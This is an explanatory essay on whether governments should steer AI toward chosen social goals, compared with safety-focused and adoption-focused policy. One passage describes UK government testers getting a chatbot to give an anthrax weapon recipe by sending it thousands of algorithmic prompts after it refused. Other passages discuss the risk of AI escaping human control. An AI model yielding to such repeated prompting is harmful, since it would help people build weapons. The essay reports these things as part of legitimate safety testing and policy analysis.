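# Goal-setting in AI policy: should governments decide which problems AI addresses?

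## What does it mean for a government to set goals for AI?

In goal-setting policy for artificial intelligence (AI), a government names social problems that AI should help solve and steers the technology toward them. For example, it might pay for AI tools to keep children healthy, or promise to buy a treatment for a rare disease if someone uses AI to find one. Most AI policy has other aims. Safety policy is meant to prevent identified harms, for example by testing models before release or restricting dangerous uses. Adoption policy is meant to get more AI built and used, largely regardless of what it is used for. Some researchers and commentators now argue that governments need goal-setting policy as well.

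Setting goals for AI could mean buying software for a tax office, deciding which data a science agency collects, subsidising private firms, or regulating which opinions a chatbot may express. A person could sensibly favour one of these and oppose another.

### One technology, many uses

Economists class a few inventions as general-purpose technologies, meaning that they have very many uses across the economy. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, contrast them with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while it was spreading. Once the market was full, output per hour stayed at its new, higher level but grew at the old rate again. A general-purpose technology has a longer-lived effect because people adopt it widely and build further inventions on it. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, looked for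 three marks of such a technology: it is pervasive, it keeps improving, and it gives rise to other innovations. They concluded that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, appears to have all three, although the productivity gains may take time to arrive.

A general-purpose technology does not determine what it is used for. Electricity powers operating theatres and slot machines equally well, and somebody has to decide how many of each to build.

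With AI, that decision mostly comes after the model exists. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. According to *Recital 97*, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. The same model can be used in a customer-service chatbot, a program that reads medical scans and a companion app for lonely people. European law therefore sets separate duties for providers of models and providers of systems, though *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that rapid development has made the two terms harder to define. Under the Act, a company that builds its own model into its own product generally has both sets of duties.

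Goal-setting proposals are mostly about how AI is used. Developers already work a good deal on what they call alignment, which means training a model to respect social and safety norms so that it refuses, for instance, to write instructions for a biological weapon. Jung (2025), in *The new politics of AI*, points out that far less work has gone into aligning the deployment of AI with a society's goals. Jung explains this partly by the goals being fuzzy and contested, and partly by the number of companies, public bodies and government departments that deployment involves, whereas a developer can adjust a model alone.

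### Three strands of policy

Carsten Jung wrote that paper for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank that describes itself as progressive, shortly before the French government hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The paper divides AI policy into three strands. It calls adoption policy "accelerationism" and safety policy "safety-ism". The third strand, "directionism", is IPPR's version of goal-setting policy, and Jung thinks it is missing.

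| Strand, in IPPR's terms | Goal | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationism | More use of AI, by making it better, easier and cheaper | Access to capital, digital infrastructure and skilled people | The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan; public supercomputers |
| Safety-ism | Avoiding clearly identified risks | Safety testing, privacy safeguards, checks for bias | The EU AI Act; national AI safety institutes |
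| Directionism | Steering innovation toward important social problems | Incentives for services and research that address those problems | Specific missions and milestones, for instance in preventive health or climate |

The examples for acceleration and safety are laws, plans and institutions that already existed in early 2025, while the example for directionism is a recommendation. The strands also overlap in practice, since the UK plan that Jung classifies as acceleration contains some missions of its own.

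Jung wants directionism to supplement the other two approaches, calling safety rules crucial and saying that acceleration measures will be needed to make AI widely available. The case for adding it rests on timing, which Jung illustrates with the car. From the 1920s, American planners and politicians rebuilt cities around the automobile without thinking hard about how that would affect social life. Los Angeles built highways through established neighbourhoods, and shops moved out to the suburbs. Jung grants that the car also brought growth and social progress, but worries that early decisions about infrastructure and design are hard to undo, so a society that wants a say over AI's direction should have it early.

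Fourteen months later, the think tank published *Acceleration is not a strategy* (Powell and Jung, 2026), which describes European governments as caught between acceleration and safety and reports that the balance had meanwhile shifted heavily toward acceleration. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, but by the summer of 2025 it had delayed its planned AI bill and published a £2 billion plan for computing power. The EU brought its AI Act into force in August 2024 and proposed easing it in November 2025. Powell and Jung think this shift is understandable, since a country that falls behind has little influence over the technology. But they regard a larger AI industry as a means to an end, and complain that governments measure success by its size.

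Powell and Jung also make a political argument that the earlier paper lacked. They cite a survey in which 34 percent of people in the UK placed AI among the top three risks to humanity. AI ranked third, behind climate change and war, up from tenth in 2022. They expect the public to tolerate the risks only if people can see what AI is for. Otherwise, they fear, people will demand blunt measures such as bans on data centres.

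The meaning of "directionism" broadened between the two papers. In 2025 it meant steering AI toward particular uses. The 2026 version adds preparing sectors such as health and education to adopt AI, curbing the market power of large technology companies, and sharing the financial gains. Someone could want strict competition law and a public stake in AI profits without wanting any government to choose among the uses of AI, so supporting the 2026 programme as a whole is not quite the same as supporting goal-setting.

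A similar complaint reached a much larger audience on May 31, 2026, when the *New York Times* published Ezra Klein's column *We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands*. The *San Juan Daily Star* reprinted it three days later as *There's something else we should be worrying about*. Klein accepts that the dangers that have filled the policy debate (mass job loss, surveillance, bioweapons, concentrated wealth and systems that escape human control) are real or at least plausible, and that policies against them are essential. But he finds a second conversation "strangely absent", one that would start by asking "How does AI benefit the public?"

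Klein's answer is that the benefits will not arrive automatically, because someone has to prepare a problem before AI can do much with it. His main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, which contributed to a Nobel Prize in 2024. AlphaFold depended on the Protein Data Bank, a catalogue of known structures that scientists had assembled laboriously and that the US National Science Foundation began funding in the 1970s. From this Klein sketches an agenda:

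- at least one highly capable model under direct public control, and computing power that universities and public agencies can afford;
- guaranteed markets for solutions to public problems, on the pattern of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that bought Covid-19 vaccines in advance;
- new public datasets, and repairs to the government data that already exists;
- AI help for citizens who deal with the state, beginning with their taxes.

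He calls it "the barest sketch". Klein and IPPR agree on what is missing, but disagree about what has received too much attention instead. Klein thinks the American debate has focused too much on harm, while Powell and Jung think European governments have focused too much on growth.

### Missions, public value and usable goals

Much of IPPR's vocabulary comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato. Her report for the European Commission, *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union* (2018), starts from the observation that innovation has a direction as well as a rate. The direction is the set of problems that new technology is developed to solve, and it can change while the rate stays the same.

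A mission sets that direction through a public goal with a measurable target and a date, which several departments and industries are meant to work toward. Mazzucato places it between a grand challenge, which is too broad to act on, and a single research project, which is too narrow to matter much. For example, one of the United Nations' development goals is to conserve the oceans. A mission within that goal might be an ocean free of plastic, and its projects might include new packaging materials, better recycling and machines that collect waste at sea. People must be able to check whether the target has been met, either with a yes or no (did the astronauts reach the moon and come back?) or with a figure measured against a baseline. The government picks the problem, leaves the solution open and expects some attempts to fail. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a similar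 definition but doesn't count an isolated prize or research grant as a mission, though either may help one along.

Mazzucato also warns against taking the moon landing too literally as a model. Apollo was mainly a technical feat, and she considers problems such as ill health harder because they involve politics, habits and institutions.

Missions are supposed to serve public value, a looser term that here means benefit to society as a whole, including benefit that no buyer pays for. If a child never develops diabetes, the child, the family and the health service all benefit, yet no company has sold anybody a cure. The ANZSOG school of government, which trains public managers in Australia and New Zealand, explains the term as what people want for their society apart from their own interest, such as fairness or care for the vulnerable. Mazzucato and Ryan-Collins (2022), in *Putting value creation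 back into "public value"*, add a claim about who creates value. In conventional economics, they write, private firms create value and the state only corrects market failures. They hold that public bodies create value too, by shaping markets toward a public purpose. One can use the term to mean benefit to society without accepting their claim, and much of the dispute over goal-setting is about it.

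Jung asks politicians to set goals such as cutting childhood obesity by 25 percent by 2035, instead of making statements like "AI will help cure cancer." The obesity goal commits a government to a result that a statistician could check in 2035. The cancer statement doesn't specify a type of cancer, a quantity or a date, and because it is a forecast about a technology, nobody has failed if it turns out to be false.

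Even the obesity goal is incomplete by Mazzucato's standard, because it does not give an age group or a baseline year for the 25 percent. Another of Jung's examples, a "fact-checked and trusted online information ecosystem" by 2030, has a date but no measure, so it would be about as hard to fail as the slogan about cancer.

The obesity goal doesn't mention AI either, and a government might reach it with school meals and sugar taxes. For goal-setting to bear on AI, somebody has to work out which parts of the problem AI could help with. Jung does this by dividing a mission into sub-targets. For example, a mission to raise healthy life expectancy by ten years by 2035 breaks down into improving the food available to people and improving health in childhood. Policymakers then look for AI applications that serve each part. Jung adds that in many cases better AI will not be enough without other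 measures, such as community health centres that reach the people concerned.

### Four things a government might set goals for

**Its own use of AI.** A government can decide which of its own tasks AI should take on. Britain has a team of AI engineers inside government and trial projects in health, education and justice. Klein's tax assistant, which would draw on what the tax authority already knows about a person's income, is another example. This is the least disputed of the four objects. Jeremy Nighohossian (2026), an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, opposes state-built AI on nearly every ground. But *The government has no business in AI*, Nighohossian's reply to Klein in the *Washington Examiner*, still says that government "absolutely should use AI tools".

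**Publicly funded research.** Governments have long chosen which science to pay for. With AI, the choice extends to datasets and computing power. Klein suggests research on rare diseases, which cause great suffering but have a small market, and on new uses for existing drugs. He also describes a project in which Microsoft and a US national laboratory used AI to screen more than 32 million materials and found an electrolyte that might improve lithium-ion batteries.

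A government can set goals for AI in the wider economy by trying to influence what private companies build and what other people buy. IPPR focuses mainly on this, because its data on British AI firms suggest that few of them work on preventing illness, and it proposes using public purchasing, funding and regulation to change that. Most of the controversy about goal-setting arises because the government is steering decisions that belong to others.

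**The values built into models.** Developers currently decide, within the law, which sources a model trusts, which requests it refuses and how it handles contested political questions. A government could set goals for these choices too, and they would be among the most sensitive goals it could set. Nighohossian asks what would happen to a state model when power changes hands, and imagines one administration giving more weight to the *Wall Street Journal* and another to the *New York Times*. This objection applies to Klein's public model because whoever builds a model has to make these choices, even if the proposal may look like a matter of access to computing. It doesn't apply to a programme that pays for tools against childhood obesity without changing the models themselves.

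### Naming priorities, and holding other uses back

Proposals also differ on how much governments should do. The weaker claim is that they should name priorities for AI and fund them, and the stronger claim is that they should also discourage or delay other uses.

Klein's column makes only the weak claim. Everything on his list adds something, whether money, data, computing power or a guaranteed buyer, and no company would lose permission to do what it does now. Jung's paper makes both claims, applied to different parts of the economy. Jung sees no need for missions for customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and AI in finance, and would leave them to existing rules and regulators. Jung makes the weak claim about areas where a society has a clear objective that AI developers are neglecting, as Jung believes is true of preventive health, and recommends finding the gaps and filling them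 with public money and other tools. A diagram in the same paper goes further and includes incentives for applications that help achieve a mission and disincentives for those that do not.

The strong claim is clearest in Jung's discussion of AI companions, AI agents on social media and news that AI tailors to each reader. Replika and Character.AI, two companion services, had about 30 million and 20 million users in 2024. Jung recommends slowing the rollout of such products while the public gains experience with them. The model is the regulatory sandbox, a controlled trial supervised by a regulator, but on a much larger scale and with real users from the start.

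This differs from safety policy, although both can delay a product. The EU AI Act already prohibits manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people, and a regulator can test a companion app against those rules. Jung would slow even an app that passed, arguing that society has not yet worked out what sort of relationships it wants between people and machines. So under the strong claim, a government might hold back a use of AI either because it contributes to no agreed goal or because nobody has agreed on a goal yet.

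The boundary between the weak and strong claims is less firm than their definitions suggest. Klein notes that demand for computing power already exceeds supply, and Nighohossian observes that skilled engineers are just as scarce. A government that uses a large share of either on its chosen problems leaves less for everyone else, even if it forbids nothing.

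## What does a policy limited to safety leave undecided?

Safety policy begins with a list of harms, so it leaves everything else to the companies that build AI and the people who use it. The EU AI Act and Britain's AI Security Institute both take this approach, the Act through law and the Institute mainly through experiments.

### What safety policy covers

The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans some practices, puts heavy duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and delayed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August. The technical standards for meeting them were late, and so were the national arrangements for checking compliance. According to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence*, these duties now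 start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI inside other products. The bans and the duties on general-purpose models already applied, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendment leaves them in place.

From December 2026, an EU ban also covers AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is closely tailored to the harm and does not depend on a view of what image generators are good for. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for such images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them out of an ordinary system that lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training to refuse. Apps for trying on clothes, medical images and cartoons remain legal.

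The AI Security Institute's staff, roughly 100 people in May 2026, try to make AI models misbehave and report what they find. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them asking a chatbot how to make an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands more prompts until it produced a recipe. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It reports them to the developers to fix, but makes no rules itself.

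The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers six areas of risk: cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, systems that act without human oversight, manipulation of people, and the effects on society as AI spreads. The institute chose them by considering how severe and widespread a harm could be, whether the most advanced AI makes it worse, and whether a government body is the best one to work on it. But it cannot order a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* how the White House asked American companies in September to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them, and how the testers regained access after 17 days.

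Medicines regulators assess both whether a drug is safe and whether it works. The provider of a high-risk AI system has to deal with bias and inaccuracy, but nobody has to judge whether the system's task is worth doing.

### What a safe model can still be used for

An AI assistant for doctors could pass every test and free up hours of a doctor's time. The doctor might use those hours to listen to patients and explain things properly, or the managers of the practice might give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The example comes from *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an essay that appeared in August 2026 on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier. The two outcomes differ in what the managers gain, but the software is equally safe in both, so testing it cannot distinguish them.

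Incentives also affect which technical faults companies fix. Users tend to like flattery, and according to the same essay, the large developers have worked hard on making models use the web and email reliably but much less on stopping them from flattering people or sounding sure of things they don't know.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applies similar reasoning to whole democracies in *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024), a column that the *Oman Observer* reprinted. He imagines the year before someone builds AI that either outperforms people at most mental tasks or acts on its own. AI is already extremely capable, but it is still directed by people, whom he calls Corporation X. The safeguards in the company's models may stop outsiders from misusing them, but they don't bind the company. Corporation X could destroy democracy if it wanted to, or it might do so by accident, by enriching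 its shareholders until inequality became too great for democracy to work. Acemoglu doubts that a rival Corporation Y would help, since competition could make both companies more ruthless.

I find this convincing about alignment and less so about safety policy as a whole.

Coming first would not make human misuse the larger danger. Acemoglu also thought in 2024 that AI was highly unlikely to be on the path to such systems, a judgement that has become much harder to defend. And some measures that safety advocates now want, such as having outside evaluators work inside AI companies, would constrain Corporation X itself.

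The proposed remedies also have little to do with goal-setting. Acemoglu wants stronger institutions to restrain technology companies and hold governments to account. The essay on Schneier's website recommends taxing profits, enforcing competition law and making companies pay for the energy they use.

Goal-setting is more directly relevant to the gap that Jung sees in preventive health, where needed products don't exist. Safety testers can reject a dangerous app, but testing doesn't supply the missing ones. A country could therefore test its AI thoroughly and still have very few tools that keep people from getting diabetes.

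Brian Chen of the research group Data & Society worries in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) that the word "safety" narrows the political agenda. Chen draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of the Truman administration, which presented the protection of Black Americans from white mobs as a right to safety from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, reformers modernised police bureaucracy while state violence dropped out of the discussion. Chen expects AI policy to shrink to audits and reporting requirements in the same way, leaving surveillance and workers' weak position unaddressed. This is a single analogy from a distant field, and a government could audit models and strengthen labour law in the same year, though it may not have enough attention for both.

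### AI companions

AI companions, chatbots that offer friendship or romance, are a good example of the limits of safety rules because existing law already covers the worst things they might do. Jung mentions a lawsuit over a Character.AI bot's possible role in encouraging a teenager's suicide. Tests before release could catch such behaviour, and the AI Act's bans and Britain's Online Safety Act might help prevent it.

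Suppose an app meets every safety rule. It tells users that it is a program, turns children away, sends anyone in crisis to a helpline and never tricks people into staying. It is also patient, admiring and available at three in the morning. The rules still don't settle whether a doctor should recommend it to a lonely widower, or whether a care home that buys it may cut the hours its staff spend talking with residents. Jung also raises the political question of how far democracy requires people online to be talking to other people.

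Some of these would become ordinary safety questions if the evidence were clear. If researchers found that regular users grew lonelier, a regulator could treat that as an injury and act on it without a theory of friendship. They might instead find that users feel less lonely but see fewer people. Whether that is a harm depends on how much human company matters for its own sake, and further measurement won't settle that.

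Supporters of a safety-only policy can reply that the state need not settle this question. Adults choose their own friends and books, and many people think a government should stay neutral about what makes a life good. The government could publish the evidence and let the widower choose. That seems right for an app he picks and pays for himself. It helps less in the care home, where someone other than the user chooses and the public may pay. A health service has to decide whether to fund companions, and either decision takes a position on their place in people's lives.

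Jung's proposal to slow the rollout is difficult in practice because these apps already have so many users. Jung is encouraged by the gradual release of ChatGPT, which left some time for public discussion and changes to the product. But OpenAI set that timetable itself, and a company whose income grows with the time people spend talking to its chatbot has much less reason to wait.

### The case for keeping the state to safety

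People who want very different things from life can still agree that they don't want strangers using software to make fake nude images of them. When the EU's lawmakers amended the AI Act, mainly to delay and simplify it, they still added a ban on this use of AI. They would probably find it harder to agree on whether AI should first help the old, the sick or the climate.

Agreement on harms is limited too. Chen describes a split between those who fear that AI will exterminate humanity and those who care about its present effects on workers, civil rights and the climate. Chen thinks politicians talk of "safe AI" partly to hold the two camps together. Agreement is probably strongest on specific injuries to identifiable people.

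Expertise is scarce as well. The AI Security Institute pays its staff, apart from senior leaders, no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them have turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Its American counterpart was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026. Legislatures also have little time to spare. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, expects AI to go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in the years Congress can take to act. If a parliament passes only one serious AI law in that time, a supporter of putting safety first would want it to deal with catastrophic risk.

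The strongest argument for putting safety first is that a society that loses control of its AI systems may never get another chance to choose what they work on, whereas a diabetes treatment that arrives five years late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards. The directors of the AI Security Institute raised a version of this worry with the British prime minister on 29 November 2026, in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

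One trend behind the letter is that AI can complete increasingly long cyber tasks alone. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute had found the length of these tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. Burnham also told a parliamentary committee that AI had apparently assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, which forced services offline.

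The argument from order is strong against anything that speeds up the most capable models. It is much weaker against a health service paying for obesity tools built on existing models, because that doesn't bring a loss of control any closer. Delay also causes harm. Amodei (2026), who wants AI to advance more slowly, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure.

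### The proposals to slow down

In 2026, part of the safety agenda shifted from making each model safe to slowing the rate at which models improve. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. In a September essay, Amodei called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up.

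In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed with principles for legislation: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

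The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers this far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood the September essay as an offer to slow to about 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading of the 14 days. He thinks the driver should stop. He allows for six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off. Waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days, while the waits that Amodei proposes for the law would add roughly 12 to 18 months.

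In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) complains about who sets the pace. When Amodei published the first essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, Karpf observes, was winning the race it proposed to slow. That is a good reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, but it does not show that the rules are unnecessary.

Even a well-designed limit on the speed of AI development would leave open what AI is used for. A 90-day wait applies equally to a model that will search for new antibiotics and to one that will write advertisements. Amodei urges people to "make wise use of the time we gain", but leaves them to decide what a wise use would be. The essay on Schneier's website rejects slowing down and argues for steering AI toward public benefit instead, partly because Chinese developers give capable models away and would undermine any pledge to hold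 back. But choosing good uses for a model does not make it controllable, so steering can't replace the safeguards that Amodei wants.

### Do the two agendas compete?

Safety policy and goal-setting compete very little for money. By May 2026 Britain had committed £360 million to the AI Security Institute, and the October budget added £120 million. Both sums are small compared with the £2 billion plan for computing power, so a minister seeking savings to fund either agenda would do better to look at adoption policy.

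Competition for staff is a more serious problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the institute against funding research or leading the use of AI in public services, because its technical staff are its most critical asset and it could easily overstretch them. Another department could take on that work. A programme against childhood obesity, for example, mostly needs people who understand diets, schools and purchasing. But it would still need a few engineers who can tell a working product from a good demonstration, and governments struggle to hire such people.

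The more a goal-setting programme restricts, the more it competes with safety for legislative time. A government that only names priorities and funds them can often do so through its budget. One that wants to restrict AI companions or personalised news would probably need a new law, and legislators would have to find time for it alongside laws on catastrophic risk. Even a targeted amendment whose most urgent part was a change of dates took the EU almost eight months to pass, from November 2025 to July 2026.

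In other respects the agendas help each other. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to set requirements for private firms that check AI models for critical infrastructure, so that public bodies know which checkers to trust. A hospital buying AI to prevent disease would benefit from the same checks. Burnham's principles for an international agreement in 2027 include both human control and maximising the benefits of AI. But a minister who has promised results from AI by a certain date has a motive to be lenient with a product that fails its tests.

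### Funding the defence first

Some safety policy already directs AI toward particular problems. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The order matters because a system for spotting new pathogens is far more useful before an engineered virus spreads than after.

Britain now spends public money in this way. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the country's October 2026 budget package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and funding for AI tools that look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two earlier pilots had helped to find and fix more than 1,000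 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The AI Security Institute also studies "differential access", arrangements that would give defenders an advantage over attackers in using powerful models.

In each of the spending programmes, a government has set a goal by naming a problem and paying for AI to help solve it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also has a goal for the whole effort, which is for Britain to become one of the hardest countries in the world to attack using AI. That goal has no measure and no date, so it would not meet Mazzucato's test for a mission.

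Someone who would limit the state to safety can defend this spending on the grounds that people need working hospital computers and protection from epidemics, whatever their other aims. But the same argument would justify spending on children's health, since nearly everyone wants healthy children too. A more promising limit would confine AI policy to dangers that AI creates or worsens and leave older problems to other departments. The Biosecurity Lab makes that limit hard to maintain, since a system that tracks biological threats would presumably detect a natural outbreak as readily as an engineered one. A government that accepts AI as a tool against natural epidemics needs a separate reason for refusing to direct it at diabetes. It might argue that private companies will do the work anyway, or that officials would choose badly, and evidence can test both claims.

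## What goes wrong when the goal is simply more use of AI?

Governments whose goals for AI go beyond safety mostly aim to increase its use. Britain, China and the European Union all have large adoption policies. Their numerical targets are mainly for the amount of AI, or for the computers, courses and money that go into it. Each also names some social purposes, but usually without setting numerical targets for them.

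### What three governments count

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it, and the government accepted nearly all of its 50 recommendations in full. Clifford recommends more computing power, data and training, support for British AI companies, and a hard push for adoption across the economy, which he thinks could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. He wants officials to ask whether each measure helps people and organisations "trying to do new and ambitious things in the UK". A company that sells AI-written advertisements could pass that test as easily as one that works on asthma.

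The plan does contain some direction. The government of the time had five missions, and Clifford wanted an AI lead for each to find where AI could help. He also wanted national tenders tied to the missions, and programme directors who could give large amounts of public computing power to important projects. In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), ministers agreed to increase public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. They promised a plan by the spring for using that capacity on the missions.

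DSIT's progress report a year later, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), counts 38 of the 50 actions as complete. In a foreword, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, says the ambition is to make Britain "the fastest adopting AI country in the G7". The accompanying infographic, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), lists £68 billion of pledged investment, a million AI courses and 185 technology start-ups worth more than $1 billion each.

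The figures for public services are more mixed, with some measuring use and others measuring results. AI now helps to read a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service (NHS), which is a measure of use. DSIT also reports that the NHS is using AI to halve treatment times for stroke patients, which matters directly to patients. Another aim, to halve the time councils take to process the simplest planning applications, would matter directly to applicants. AI tutoring tools, which schools are due to try out, could reach up to 450,000 children on free school meals. They are meant to narrow the gap between poorer pupils and the rest, but DSIT doesn't say by how much.

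Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School in London, was unimpressed by the update. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, Li (2026) wrote, "If success were measured by activity, Britain would be leading the world." Li was looking for economic gains, so people who don't care about missions can share the complaint.

Britain also surveys its businesses. For the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses in early 2026 and asked which AI they use, how many staff use it and how often, and how it has affected costs and productivity. This is more informative than a count of users, but it doesn't cover effects on anyone outside the business.

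China's targets are simpler and much higher. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a plan usually known as AI Plus. It sets a "penetration rate" of more than 70 percent by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030, for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices. The devices include connected cars, AI phones, robots and wearables. The target doesn't specify whether the rate is a percentage of people, households or companies. A follow-up for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, available in English from CSET, adds a plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

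AI Plus has many social goals beyond its targets, but no measures for them. The State Council wants good health assistants that everyone can use, teaching that adapts to each pupil, and AI that helps with elder care, childcare and disability. It also wants to guide innovation toward fields that create many jobs.

China's State Council promotes AI companions both as a consumer product and as a source of emotional comfort. If a lonely widower installs one, he presumably counts toward the country's 90 percent target, even if he then sees less of his family.

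The EU's Apply AI Strategy followed on 8 October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission launches two strategies to speed up AI uptake in European industry* (2025) presents it as a way to speed up the use of AI in key industries and the public sector. *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), a briefing from Luxembourg's innovation agency, Luxinnovation, puts the starting point at 13.5 percent of EU businesses using AI, and 12.6 percent of small and medium-sized ones. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Adoption Bet*, the strategy mobilises €1 billion and has "flagship" initiatives for the public sector and ten industries, from robotics to energy.

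Picking industries is a weak form of direction because an industry is not a problem. AI in health care could mean cancer screening or billing software. The Commission is a little more specific about health care. According to EPR's *Apply AI Strategy aims to boost AI adoption in education and healthcare*, it wants AI to support clinical decisions, cut paperwork and improve outcomes for patients. The goal of better outcomes could become a mission if it included a specific disease, a numerical target and a deadline.

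### Why the count can rise while the problem stays

US federal agencies publish a list of the ways they use AI, which grew from 1,757 entries to 3,611 in a year. The Beeck Center, a social impact centre at Georgetown University, examined what some of these tools are for in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (2026). It found that a significant share are used to look for fraud, rule-breaking and other risks.

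The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, uses roughly 250 AI models and about 500 staff to help review four to five million claims a day. The tax service has 126 uses of AI, including models that select which returns to audit. Americans fail to collect more than $140 billion a year in federal benefits they are eligible for, partly because the paperwork and checks are too hard. The agencies could double their uses of AI again without helping any of these people receive a payment.

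The Beeck Center's evidence for a general pattern is fairly thin. Its finding that about half of federal uses support internal functions such as finance and personnel comes from an analysis of the 2024 lists, before the total doubled. Internal tools also don't necessarily monitor people; some might schedule building repairs. And catching fraud is a public purpose, as the Beeck Center accepts, because stolen money can't pay for care. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced that AI-assisted enforcement had helped stop more than $14.6 billion of alleged health care fraud. It is safer to conclude that the total of 3,611 uses doesn't measure how much of the government's AI helps people get what they are owed.

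Wisconsin's licensing department, by contrast, used AI to shorten the wait for the licences that nurses, contractors and cosmetologists need to work legally. In 2023 and 2024 it issued 35 percent more licences than in any earlier two-year period, and the Beeck Center reports an estimated $54 million in extra wages for people who started their jobs sooner. AI may not account for all of these gains, because the number of applicants could also have grown. But the figures measure benefits to workers rather than the use of AI, so they would have looked just as good if the department had achieved the same results by hiring more clerks.

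An adoption target can also change which tools people choose, because the easiest way to raise a count is to add simple tools. Powell and Jung cite British government research that found AI adoption is concentrated on easy uses rather than difficult, high-impact ones. They also complain that many projects meant to show AI's promise are small. One they mention converts text to British spelling, and it would count as much as a stroke scanner in a list of tools.

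Counting uses of AI also doesn't reward anyone for rejecting a tool. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) criticises US state officials who work out how to use an AI system before asking whether to use it. Such systems already affect food aid, health coverage and disability payments for tens of millions of people on low incomes. If an agency tested a system for benefit claims, found that it cut off eligible families and cancelled it, the agency would serve the public well but lower its count of AI uses by one.

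Counts of use have practical advantages. Officials can collect them within a year, whereas finding out whether a tutoring programme changed children's lives may take a decade. Low adoption is also a useful warning, because a tool that nobody uses can't help anybody. But it is a mistake to measure only use. For chest X-rays, officials would next measure how much sooner patients with lung cancer begin treatment.

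### Does the backlash show a demand for direction?

If IPPR is right that people will tolerate AI's risks only when they can see what it is for, policies that push adoption could backfire by provoking opposition. Powell and Jung support this with the British survey that ranked AI third among risks to humanity, though well behind climate change (49 percent) and war (48 percent). They also cite a Pew Research Center finding that only 16 percent of people around the world are more excited than concerned about AI, and describe a growing number of protests, a boycott movement called QuitGPT and a protest book by 10,000 authors. In an IPPR press release (2026), Powell warns that concern "could quickly turn into outright opposition" if governments can't show how AI will improve lives.

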